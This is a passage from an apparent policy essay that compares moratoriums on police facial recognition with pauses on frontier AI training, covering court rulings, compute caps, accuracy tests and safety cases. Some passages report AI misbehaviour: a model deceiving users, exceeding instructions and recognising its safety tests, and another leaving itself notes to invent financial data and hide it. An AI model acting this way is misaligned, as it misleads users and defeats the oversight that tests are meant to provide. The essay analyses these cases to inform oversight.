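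If a development moratorium starts after a model has been trained, the delay is very hard to undo. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, which take up about one terabyte for the largest openly published models and so fit on a portable drive. Training also leaves many copies on different chips. A developer could delete every copy and still have no way to prove it to a rival state, so Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem". Because a few chips are enough to run the model, a government that acted after training might have to watch every small cluster of chips in the country, rather than the small number of large data centres it would have had to watch before.

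The two kinds of moratorium also interrupt different work. If a country suspends police use of facial recognition, officers immediately lose a way to search for kidnapped children, but engineers can keep reducing the errors. If it suspends frontier training, hospitals can keep using today's models, but patients lose the benefits better models would have brought later. A use moratorium on frontier AI would cause far greater immediate losses than a training moratorium, because it would take existing tools away from everyone who relies on them.

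### When building is already an intrusion

*When bodies become data* (2021), by the freedom-of-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, called for a moratorium on both "development and deployment" of all biometric technologies, by states and companies, until its recommendations were in place. These included laws on data storage, public debate before any deployment, and remedies for people whose rights had been violated. Two others were permanent bans, on biometric mass surveillance and on software said to recognise emotions.

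ARTICLE 19 included development in its call for a moratorium partly because people treat the existence of a technology as a reason to use it. Once a city has paid for a face-matching system, officials who leave it switched off have to explain the waste. The worry is reasonable, but the call is very broad. ARTICLE 19 counts fingerprints and phone unlocking among biometric technologies, so the moratorium, read literally, would stop an engineer from making a phone's fingerprint reader more reliable. ARTICLE 19 also wants the law to require tests for accuracy and racial bias. A legislature could write that requirement during the moratorium, but without new evidence from systems engineers had tried to improve.

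The case for suspending development as well as use is stronger when building the system means taking data from people. Clearview's software searches public websites for pictures of faces, copies them, and makes a template of 512 numbers for each face. A client uploads a photograph and receives the matching pictures with links to their sources. By early 2021 the company had collected more than three billion images without asking for anyone's consent.

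In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021), four privacy regulators found that collecting images and creating face templates already amounted to mass identification and surveillance, mostly of people who would never be implicated in a crime. They disagreed with Clearview, whose position implied that harm begins with use, if at all. The company had told them that any harm from these practices was hypothetical, and had compared a search of its database to typing someone's name into Google.

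During the investigation, Clearview offered something close to a conditional moratorium on use. It had left the Canadian market in July 2020 and was "prepared to consider" staying out for two more years while the regulators wrote guidance. During that time, it would try to limit its collection of images it could identify as Canadian. In return, it suggested that the regulators suspend the investigation and withhold their report. The regulators refused, and recommended that Clearview stop offering the service in Canada, stop collecting images of Canadians' faces and delete those it had.

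Later events support the regulators' decision. According to *Beyond BC* (2026), an account of a court ruling by the law firm Borden Ladner Gervais, Clearview kept collecting facial images of people in British Columbia after it stopped marketing there. By 2025 its worldwide database held tens of billions of images. If the regulators had accepted two years without sales, Clearview could have resumed sales with a much larger database, and the people in it would have gained little from the wait.

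British Columbia's privacy commissioner turned the recommendations into a binding order, which the province's Court of Appeal upheld in February 2026. Clearview claimed that it could not keep one province's residents out of its database. The judge noted that the company had already stopped collecting images and blocked searches for Illinois after a lawsuit there, according to Biometric Update's *Appeals Court confirms Clearview AI biometric data collection violates BC privacy law*. In April 2026 Clearview applied to the Supreme Court of Canada for a further appeal (docket, *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia*, 2026).

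British courts have been deciding a similar question. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it held. In *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), three Upper Tribunal judges held that "behavioural monitoring" can include automatically collecting, sorting and storing data for someone else to use later, even if no person is watching. The judges returned the case to a lower tribunal, but Clearview obtained permission to appeal first, as the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) notes. Clearview told the Court of Appeal that the law covers only companies that do the monitoring themselves, and that the deletion order would put it out of business.

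These rulings fault how Clearview collected images of faces, and would not stop an engineer from using images of paid volunteers to improve face-matching software. A moratorium on facial recognition could make the same distinction, suspending police use and the mass collection of face images while allowing other research. That would be narrower than ARTICLE 19's call but would still stop a company from building a database while waiting to return to the market.

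A frontier model can also do harm before anyone sells it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Barnett describes another, hypothetical danger, in which a model that can automate AI research finds much better training methods simply by running. The developer could keep such a model inside the company. A moratorium on sales would not address either danger, so a use moratorium for frontier AI has to cover the developer's own use, as Amodei's proposed wait between models does. The authorities would still rely on the developer to comply in private, which is one reason to intervene before training.

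### Why pause proposals count computation

To suspend the training of dangerous models, a government has to specify in advance which training runs the suspension covers. It can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so training compute is an easier criterion to use. Developers plan their compute beforehand, inspectors can estimate it from the number of chips and the running time, and a few factories make nearly all the chips.

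Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, gather existing ideas for controlling compute into what they call a Compute Pause Button. In outline, it would work like this:

1. Governments agree on a cap on the compute that anyone may use to train a model, and on how many advanced chips companies may make or sell.
2. Manufacturers register their chips, and sellers check who is buying them, so that inspectors know where large numbers of chips are.
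3. The chips help to enforce the cap. A chip might stop after a set number of calculations, for instance, or work only while its owner holds a current licence.
4. Auditors check the records afterwards, and regulators fine offenders or seize their chips.

They compare this to income tax, where a government sets the rates, has employers withhold tax from wages and audits people later. To start a pause, the authorities could lower the cap or stop renewing licences for large training runs.

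The cap limits the total number of calculations in a run, but inspectors would also monitor the speed of each cluster (a group of connected chips). Some proposals would start closer scrutiny at 10^20 operations per second. At full efficiency, a cluster that fast could reach a cap of 10^26 FLOP in 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days. In practice it would take longer, but monthly inspections might still miss a run until after it had passed the cap.

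Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have not finished the necessary changes to the chips. Barnett adds that the monitoring equipment would have to withstand attacks by governments trying to cheat. If rival states didn't trust the equipment, they might have to switch their AI chips off and let each other's inspectors check. The hospital in the earlier example would then lose its existing model as well, and a development moratorium would no longer be the less disruptive choice for people who use AI today.

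### What a fixed cap allows after three years

Like Aguirre's limit, any fixed cap on compute becomes looser as algorithms improve. If efficiency grows by a factor a each year, then after t years a run of C FLOP achieves as much as a run of

C × a^t

would have achieved at the start. Suppose governments fix the cap at 10^26 FLOP. With a threefold gain each year, a run at the cap is worth 10^26 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP, after three years. With a sixfold gain it is worth about 2.2 × 10^28. The last column below shows how far governments would have to lower the cap by then to keep developers at the original level of performance.

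| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a 10^26 FLOP run is worth after three years | Cap needed after three years to allow no progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10^28 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 10 times | 1 × 10^29 | 1 × 10^23 |

A fixed cap on training compute still slows development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that the compute in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Combined with a threefold annual gain in efficiency, that gives fifteenfold growth in effective compute a year without a cap, or about 3,400-fold over three years. With the cap, only efficiency would improve, and growth over three years would be 27-fold.

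Researchers disagree widely about how much less compute is needed each year to reach a given level of AI performance. Ho and colleagues (2024) studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the 95 per cent interval for that estimate as 4.5 to 14.3 months, which is a yearly gain of between 1.8-fold and 6.3-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of about sixfold, but its results range from no gain to fiftyfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. These estimates rest on little data because developers rarely publish how much compute they used.

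The highest estimate, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), is 16-fold to 60-fold for 2023 to 2025. It measures how quickly developers match a level of capability that someone has already reached. This can be easier than going further, because a developer can train a small model on a larger model's answers, a method called distillation. Epoch AI points out that distillation alone won't take developers beyond the abilities of the best existing model. The catch-up rate would show how soon others could reproduce a dangerous model below the cap if someone had already trained one before the cap took effect. Otherwise, it would probably exaggerate how quickly the cap loses its effect.

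Another reason to expect slower erosion is that many of the best methods save more compute in large runs than in small ones. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about 6 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to this change. Developers have therefore gained efficiency partly by making their runs larger, which a cap would prevent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which fixed compute eventually stops capabilities from rising. It also suggests that researchers facing a long-term limit might get better at small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The experiments showing that savings grow with scale went no higher than 10^18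 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the cap in the example, so it is uncertain how well their results apply to frontier models.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a panel of experts who would lower the cap when a model matched earlier performance with less compute. Governments would also have to inspect smaller clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if training became three times as efficient each year, a model that needed 10,000 chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. Developers might also learn to split one run among many small sites. Barnett thinks governments would probably have to restrict some research into better algorithms if a halt lasted more than a few months. Inspectors might then interview researchers about their work, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

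### Evidence that would favour each scope

A moratorium on use makes most sense if the harm comes mainly from what people do with a finished system, and if they stop when told to. For facial recognition, auditors could check compliance by comparing police search logs and suppliers' records with what each force has declared. If the records matched the declarations for several years, there would be less reason to suspend research as well. If auditors kept finding hidden accounts, or if suppliers kept collecting face images to use once sales resumed, the moratorium should also cover suppliers and their databases.

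Requiring companies to report every serious incident involving frontier AI would help governments decide whether to suspend release or development. If most incidents occurred during training or internal use, a moratorium on release would come too late to prevent them. If nearly all followed release, governments could concentrate on release. A reliable way to prove that a developer had deleted a model would also weaken the case for stopping training, because states could then undo a mistake. The case would be stronger if inspectors could detect secret training runs. Two governments could test this by each hiding a harmless run and letting the other's inspectors look for it.

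Testing algorithms at much larger scales would show how long a cap could work. Suppose the danger begins at the equivalent of 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the cap in the example. Developers who obey the cap would reach that point in about six and a half years if efficiency doubles each year, or in two years if it increases tenfold each year.

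## What would show that safeguards are adequate

A government that suspends a technology has to decide what evidence would justify ending the suspension. Some evidence concerns the rules. An official can read the law, check that a watchdog exists and find out whether it has ever stopped anyone. Other evidence concerns the system itself, which engineers can test to measure how often it fails. Bachelet's conditions for live facial recognition required both kinds, while proposals about frontier AI mostly require technical evidence. Courts and laboratories have examined facial recognition for years, so its record is a good guide to what each kind of evidence can establish.

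### When having a law is not enough

The leading British case is the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). On 21 December 2017 the force parked a van with facial recognition cameras in Queen Street, a busy shopping area in Cardiff. Its watchlists held one person suspected of a serious crime, 382 people wanted on warrants and 536 other suspects, in effect everyone suspected of a crime in the force's area. In eight hours the software produced ten possible matches, of which eight were correct and led to two arrests. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said he had passed within ten feet of the van without seeing a sign about the cameras. He challenged that operation, another outside a defence exhibition, and the force's continuing use of the cameras.

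South Wales Police already had rules to follow. Data protection law applied, a national code of practice covered surveillance cameras, and the force had its own written policies. Its software immediately deleted the template of anyone who did not match. A lower court thought this was enough, but the Court of Appeal allowed three of Bridges's five grounds of appeal and declared the use unlawful:

- The rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. One permitted category was people "simply of possible interest" to the force for intelligence purposes.
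- The force's data protection impact assessment, a document in which an organisation works out how its use of personal data could harm people, was inadequate.
- The force had breached its duty to consider equality, because it had never checked whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities.

*Use of automatic facial recognition technology unlawful* (Tomlinson, 2020) calls this case the first successful legal challenge to the technology. As the law firm Gowling WLG explains, the judges found the police's use of it on the two days in question proportionate overall. It was still unlawful, partly because the same rules would have allowed a much more intrusive operation the following week.

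If a moratorium had required only that "a law governs the use of facial recognition", a minister could have declared the condition met in 2019. *Bridges* suggests a better check, which is to give two officers the rules and the same list of names, and ask each who may go on the watchlist. If they can lawfully reach opposite answers about the same person, the rules leave the decision to the officers.

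The European Court of Human Rights ruled on a worse case three years later. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a political activist, and the police found pictures on Telegram, a messaging service. The Human Rights Guide's *Glukhin v. Russia* summarises his account that they used facial recognition to identify him from screenshots, then used live cameras several days later to find and arrest him. A Russian court convicted him of failing to notify the authorities of a solo demonstration.

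The Russian government argued that its legislation authorised facial recognition, according to the Federal Bar Association's *Glukhin v. Russia*. It let the authorities process biometric data in connection with the administration of justice, which could cover almost any court case. It did not limit the technology to particular crimes or people, and it provided no procedure for authorising a search or supervising the police. The judges at the European Court of Human Rights strongly doubted that such a law was good enough. They held unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression, according to the court's *Use of facial-recognition technology breached rights of Moscow underground protestor* (2023).

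The Russian authorities would have lost *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) even with a more precise law, because the European Court of Human Rights also held that the interference met no "pressing social need". Glukhin had protested peacefully and endangered nobody, and his offence was minor. A precise statute allowing the police to track down every unregistered protester would pass the two-officers check but still violate the right to privacy.

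The judgment in *Glukhin v. Russia* does not prohibit police facial recognition. Cocito (2024) reads it as leaving room for the technology where detailed rules and adequate safeguards exist. Some lawyers worry that a court focused on procedure may approve mass surveillance once a government has written enough rules for it. The court's finding on necessity partly addresses this concern, but a government investigating a more serious crime would have a better chance of satisfying the court.

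*Glukhin* also shows why an official has to inspect institutions as well as read laws. Russian law did not require the police to record their use of facial recognition or tell Glukhin about it, so he had trouble proving they had used it. By the time he won, Russia had left the Council of Europe, the court's parent organisation, so the judgment was unlikely to change what happened in the Moscow metro.

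### The law Britain has promised

After *Bridges*, the ICO (2020) said public trust required a clear legal framework. At the start of December 2026, Britain still had no statute specifically governing police facial recognition. Forces relied on general law and their own policies, such as the Metropolitan Police policy that the High Court upheld in April.

The law the Home Office proposed in November would answer some of the criticisms in *Bridges*. Compulsory independent tests would prevent a force from using software that nobody had checked for bias. Putting the criteria for watchlists and locations into statute would stop a force from loosening them by rewriting its own policy. But if Parliament merely told each force to publish a policy, officers could have nearly as much discretion as before. The proposed watchdog could seek an injunction only in extreme cases, so its usefulness would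 depend partly on how often it inspected the police and whether they acted on milder criticism.

### How accurate facial recognition is

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is the best-known early research on bias. It tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs got up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women wrong, but no more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. These figures do not show how often police matching produces false alerts, because the programs did not compare faces with a watchlist.

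The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested the accuracy of face matching in 2019, using 189 algorithms and about 18 million photographs. Many algorithms wrongly matched pictures of two different people 10 to 100 times as often when the faces were Asian or African American as when they were white. The gap varied greatly between algorithms, and some that searched a whole database showed little difference. A government therefore has to test the particular product its police use, because results for facial recognition in general, good or bad, are of little use in judging that product.

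In 2023, Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested NEC's facial recognition software, which the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police used with live cameras. Volunteers whose photographs were on a watchlist walked past the cameras among ordinary crowds. With the similarity threshold set at 0.6, the software detected 89 per cent of the volunteers. It gave about one false alert for every 6,000 people who passed when the watchlist held 10,000 names, and about one for every 60,000 when it held 1,000.

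NPL found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at a threshold of 0.6. At 0.58 and 0.56, Black people were significantly more likely than others to cause a false alert. There were no false alerts at 0.64 or above.

A test can find "no significant difference" between groups even when the software is biased. Suppose equal numbers of Black and white people walk past a camera and it gives twelve false alerts, eight for Black people and four for white people. Even if the software were equally accurate for both groups, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 39 per cent of the time. A test with so few errors can't distinguish an unbiased system from one that is twice as bad for one group. More accurate software makes fewer errors, so testers need a larger crowd to compare groups.

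In 2025 NPL reported much larger differences in other software, which police use to compare a face in a stored picture with those in a national database. The table shows how often, at a low threshold, a search for someone not in the database returned a false match.

| Group | False matches per 10,000 searches |
|---|---|
| White people | 4 |
| Asian people | 400 |
| Black people | 550 |
| Black men | 40 |
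| Black women | 990 |

The rate for Black women was about 25 times the rate for Black men, so the average for Black people hides most of the problem. A regulator who compared only ethnic groups, or only men and women, would have missed this difference.

Raising the threshold reduces the bias but also makes the software less useful. *The Guardian* and Liberty Investigates, a journalism organisation, reported that police leaders raised it after learning of the results. The share of searches that produced a possible match then fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained, and the leaders reversed the decision. The Home Office later bought a replacement algorithm and said that independent tests had found no significant bias in it. A moratorium that ended when the software passed a test would not have prevented that reversal, so the condition for lifting a moratorium should also fix the threshold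 at which the police may use the software.

### What the error rates mean on a street

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a live camera and 20 of them are on the watchlist. The software detects 90 per cent of the people on the list and gives one false alert for every 6,000 others. The results are roughly:

- true alerts: 20 × 0.9 = 18
- false alerts: 99,980 ÷ 6,000 ≈ 17

The police can truthfully report that the software is wrong about only one passer-by in 6,000, while a civil liberties group can report, also truthfully, that almost half of the alerts are wrong. In Queen Street, 20 per cent of the alerts were wrong (two of the ten possible matches).

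The share of wrong alerts also depends on how many people on the watchlist walk past. If only two pass the same camera, with the software unchanged, it will give about two true alerts and still about 17 false ones, so roughly 90 per cent will be wrong. Bachelet's requirement that there be no significant accuracy problems could therefore be met at one station and not at another, unless a government first chose which of these rates it meant.

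A false alert does not always lead to a wrongful stop. In South Wales, an officer compared the two pictures before anyone approached the person, and in one of the two false matches in Queen Street no one intervened. A test of the software alone leaves out both this protection and the possibility that a tired officer will trust the computer.

Even if engineers eliminated all 17 false alerts, the police would still scan 99,980 people they are not looking for, and whether the 20 on the list belong there would still be a legal question. In Moscow, facial recognition apparently worked well, since the police found the man they wanted. The violation was using it against a peaceful protester. Accuracy can still affect legality, as it did in *Bridges*, because a force that never checks for bias breaks its equality duty, but perfect accuracy would resolve only that part of the case.

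### Safety cases

For frontier AI, the technical demonstration usually proposed is a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. The idea comes from industries in which accidents can kill (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes how engineers show that safeguards are adequate. They first draw a boundary around the system, with the parts they control inside it. They specify the conditions in which it will operate, identify the harm it could cause and estimate how likely and how severe that harm is. Then they add protections and collect evidence that these work. This process runs from the design stage until the system goes out of service.

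For a railway signal, the boundary might contain the lamp, the wiring and the sensors on the track. Engineers would have to show that the signal turns red when a train is ahead, within a given range of temperatures and even if one sensor breaks. They can list the ways a sensor can break because they know how sensors work.

Long thinks it is unclear how to apply these methods to advanced AI. An agent that can write programs and use the internet has no comparably limited set of operating conditions. Engineers also usually assure a system against accidents in its intended use and treat sabotage separately, but a misaligned model might itself try to get around the protections. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous future models. It adds that regulators need the staff and skill to review the arguments,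 which could run to hundreds of pages.

Anthropic has published sketches of arguments that safeguards are adequate. Its researchers think a mathematical guarantee of safety is probably infeasible, and would ideally put an upper limit on the probability that training or releasing a model causes a catastrophe. Somebody would still have to decide how low that limit should be.

After several of its models misbehaved in training, OpenAI proposed applying the idea during training, before a model is released. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". This stage of training rewards a model for completing tasks. The company called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded that it could not yet make them as rigorous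 as those for aviation or nuclear power.

The guidelines specify what such documentation should cover. Developers would check training tasks for ways to cheat, and would hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from the programs that grade it, so that the model does not learn to disguise that reasoning. They would also have their own models attack the sandbox, the closed computing environment where training takes place, to find gaps before a later model does. A monitoring system would automatically pause a run if it detected a serious violation. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company.

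Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, praised the list but doubted that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. Listing known dangers does not show that there are no others. The approvals he describes would come from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, all inside OpenAI. By November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

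Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to relying on safety cases, even with outside auditors, because the auditors would have no agreed way to assess them. Checks before release would also fail to address other dangers, such as the theft of a company's training methods. He compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. OpenAI's proposal applies during training, which partly meets the objection about timing, but it doesn't meet the objection that nobody knows what a convincing safety case would look like.

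### What a clean test record can prove

Tests can show that a model is dangerous. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because tests showed that it deceived users more than its predecessor and exceeded its instructions. Proving that a model is safe is much harder, because testers have to rule out failures they have not seen.

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is

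(1 − p)^n.

If a safeguard passes n independent tests without failing, testers can set an upper limit on p, its probability of failure per test, with 95 per cent confidence. The limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

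If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, testers can conclude only that its failure rate is probably below 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, a billion uses would still produce about a million failures. To show that the rate is probably below one in a billion, testers would need about three billion tests without a failure.

The true rate may be far below the limit, and most failures would do little harm. For a facial recognition camera, a limit of one error in a thousand might be acceptable if officers checked every alert and people could get mistakes corrected. That limit is not reassuring when a failure could let a model take control of other companies' computers, because even one such failure might be too many.

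The rule also assumes the tests are independent. If a developer makes 3,000 tests by changing the names and numbers in 30 basic tasks, the model may handle every version of a task the same way. The tests then count as closer to 30, which gives a limit of about 10 per cent.

It also assumes that the tests resemble real use. After an earlier model misbehaved during internal use, OpenAI concluded that evaluations are most useful when they match the kinds of tasks people actually give a model and how long it works on them. A ten-minute test may not reveal what an agent will do on the third day of a difficult project. OpenAI based new tests on the failures it had observed. Such tests help against similar failures but are less useful against new ones.

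A model that recognises tests undermines this assumption more seriously. OpenAI's Astra detected about half of its safety tests. Suppose a model recognises 1,500 of 3,000 tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 1,500 show how it behaves when it thinks a task is real, so the limit doubles to 0.2 per cent. Even that is optimistic, because the tests it recognises are probably the ones with the most obvious temptations to misbehave. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers would measure how often a model recognises tests and stop if the rate passes a set level. This is sensible, but a model might recognise a test without showing it.

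Models can also outgrow tests of dangerous abilities. For example, one model might solve 98 of 100 hacking tasks, the hardest of which takes a human expert two days, and its successor might solve 99. The successor might be only slightly better, or it might be able to do work that takes an expert two months, and it would score 99 in either case. A developer could write harder tasks, but they take longer to create and check, and the next model may arrive before they are ready. If a lifting condition depends on a named set of tests, somebody has to be able to replace them.

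Reports of real incidents can fill some of the gaps. In September 2026 OpenAI published six cases of AI misbehavior, including one in which a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. The company cautioned that the cases did not show how often its models behaved like this, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. To estimate that rate, outsiders would also need to know how many times people had used the models and how many failures the monitors had missed.

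### Requiring both kinds of evidence

*Facial Recognition Moratorium Briefing #2* (Owen, Ruths and colleagues, 2020) sets out both technical and legal conditions for lifting a moratorium on public use of facial recognition in Canada. The conditions include evidence about accuracy and bias, rules on data, privacy protections, ways of holding users to account, and assessments of the effects on society. Under these conditions, the moratorium should continue if the software passes its tests but data protection remains weak.

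Requiring both a law and a test means that neither the police, by buying a better camera, nor a minister, by passing a law, can satisfy the conditions alone. It also means that the slower process determines when the moratorium ends. If engineers fix the software in one year and Parliament takes six to pass the law, the police must wait five years to use a system that already works. *Glukhin* is an example of what can happen if the police do not wait, though supporters of the technology would call such a delay excessive.

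Measures like those proposed for frontier AI are beginning to appear in law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) examines California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which makes large developers report serious incidents and publish how they manage catastrophic risks. An official can check that the documents exist, much as a court can check for an impact assessment, but the law does not require the state's approval before a company trains or releases a model. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general sought something closer to a moratorium when he asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until OpenAI had guardrails approved by a third party.

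OpenAI's position on the law is mixed. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called on the company's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements. But in the company's earlier blueprint for a federal law, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, a government centre's role would be to evaluate the most capable models and recommend changes, "not to approve or block deployments". The agency in Amodei's November proposal could block a model, so it is much closer to an authority that can switch off police cameras.

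These proposals mostly lack a counterpart to the rules on watchlists. Laws on facial recognition restrict the people who operate it, whereas a safety case for a frontier model mainly has to show that the model will do what its developer intends. Suppose a company proves that its model is perfectly obedient, then tells it to break into a rival's network. The safety case would still be correct. Computer-crime law already forbids the break-in, but outsiders would have to discover it before the law could be enforced. A legal safeguard comparable to those in *Bridges* would specify who may give such a model instructions and for what purposes, and would require records that an independent inspector could read.

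## Who ends a moratorium, and what happens if nobody does

Good evidence about safeguards can restart a suspended activity only if someone acts on it, and the terms of the moratorium determine what happens if nobody does. Governments and scientists have tried several arrangements since the 1970s, with very different results.

### A date in California, a study in New York

In October 2019 California's governor signed Assembly Bill 1215, which stopped the state's police from using facial recognition with body cameras, either live or on recorded footage. It did not cover fixed cameras. The ban took effect on 1 January 2020 and expired on 1 January 2023, an end date set in the law itself.

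The legislators had justified the ban partly by the software's mistakes with women, young people and people of colour, but they did not ask anyone to check whether those mistakes had become rarer by 2023. The ban lapsed because a 2022 bill to remove its end date failed in the state Senate, and a 2023 bill to restore it also did not become law. No official ever decided that the police could safely resume using the software, and the police groups that had opposed the ban only needed the renewal to fail.

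Whether a moratorium ends can depend more on what the law does by default than on what legislators think. Suppose that 45 members of a 100-seat parliament want to keep a moratorium, 45 want to end it and 10 abstain, and that changing the law takes 51 votes. Neither side has enough votes to renew or repeal the moratorium, so it ends if it has a sunset date and continues if it doesn't.

New York State designed its moratorium on biometric identification in schools to continue if nobody acted to end it. In January 2020 the school district in Lockport, near Buffalo, switched on a facial recognition system meant to spot people barred from its buildings. Some parents objected, and in December 2020 the state suspended the purchase and use of biometric identification in all public and private schools. The suspension would last until 1 July 2022 or until the state education commissioner authorised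 the technology, whichever came later. She could not authorise it before the state's technology office had published a study.

The study came out in August 2023, more than a year after the date in the law, and schools had to wait. It concluded that the risks of facial recognition in schools might outweigh the benefits, citing higher rates of false matches for several groups, including children, and doubts that the cameras would prevent many shootings. About 70 per cent of school shooters between 1980 and 2019 had been current students, whom a system looking for barred outsiders would probably let in. Lockport's officials had defended their system as a way to stop an intruder before an attack. In September 2023 the commissioner, Betty Rosa, prohibited facial recognition in schools but let districts decide about other biometric tools, such as fingerprint readers.

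Unlike California's law, New York's gave an official, Rosa, the power to lift the moratorium and required her to consider evidence first. It listed subjects for the study but set no standard that the technology had to meet, so she had wide discretion. A commissioner who favoured the cameras could have read the same study and approved them with conditions. The delay also shows how an official who dislikes a technology could keep it suspended by letting a study drag on.

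### When the condition is a new law

Virginia's restriction on police facial recognition lasted one year. From 1 July 2021, local and campus police could not buy or use the technology unless a state law expressly authorised it. The restriction had no end date and did not apply to the state police. In 2022 the legislature passed a law that permitted specified uses from 1 July, such as identifying a suspect or a crime victim. The law forbade tracking people live in public and using a match to establish probable cause for a warrant. The American Civil Liberties Union of Virginia opposed the change.

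The new law also allows state purchasing officials to approve a product only if its algorithm has scored at least 98 per cent "true positives" in a test by NIST, the US standards institute, on data relevant to its use. Its performance must also vary little between demographic groups. These requirements are easy to check, and a new product can qualify without another vote.

A true-positive score measures how often software finds someone who is in the database, not how often it wrongly offers a match for someone who isn't. Suppose the police run 1,000 searches, and 300 of the people they are looking for are in the database. Software that scores 98 per cent will find 294 of them. If it wrongly offers a match in 5 per cent of the other 700 searches, it will point to 35 innocent people. If it does so in 20 per cent, it will point to 140, and its score will still be 98 per cent. NIST also publishes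 false-match rates, but Virginia's legislators set no maximum for them.

Italy has waited much longer for its law. In December 2021 its parliament suspended the installation and use of facial recognition cameras in public places until a law governed them or until the end of 2023, whichever came first. It later extended the deadline to the end of 2025. Rete Diritti Umani Digitali (2026), a coalition of Italian campaign groups, explains that the suspension prevents a cinema or supermarket owner from installing the cameras. The police may use facial recognition if the national privacy authority gives a favourable opinion, and judicial authorities may use it without one.

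Parliament extended the suspension again in early 2026, to the end of 2027, but apparently too late to avoid a gap. The extension was part of a law published on 28 February (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Legge 27 febbraio 2026, n. 26*, 2026), and such amendments take effect the day after publication (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Testo coordinato Decreto Milleproroghe 2026*, 2026). That would mean no suspension was in force for the first 59 days of the year, although general data protection law still applied. A shopkeeper who installed cameras in January could argue that he had not violated the moratorium.

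Rules for the police took effect on 30 September under Legislative Decree 160, as Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. The police may now use live facial recognition to look for fugitives, missing people and people suspected of particularly serious crimes. During an investigation, a prosecutor must request each use and a judge must normally authorise it, specifying the person, the area and the purpose. TecnoAndroid's *Riconoscimento facciale AI, la polizia lo usa dal 30 settembre* (2026) adds that an authorisation lasts at most a week but can be extended.

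The government wrote this decree under powers delegated by parliament. The draft in Camera dei deputati's *Atto del Governo n. 418* (2026) came from the prime minister and three ministers, including the interior minister, and parliamentary committees could only give an opinion on it. The committees seem to have had less influence than a European Commission spokesperson's warning in late July that EU law prohibited facial recognition in publicly accessible spaces. The cabinet then approved a version with stronger safeguards, including review by both a prosecutor and a judge and no permanent biometric archive, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026).

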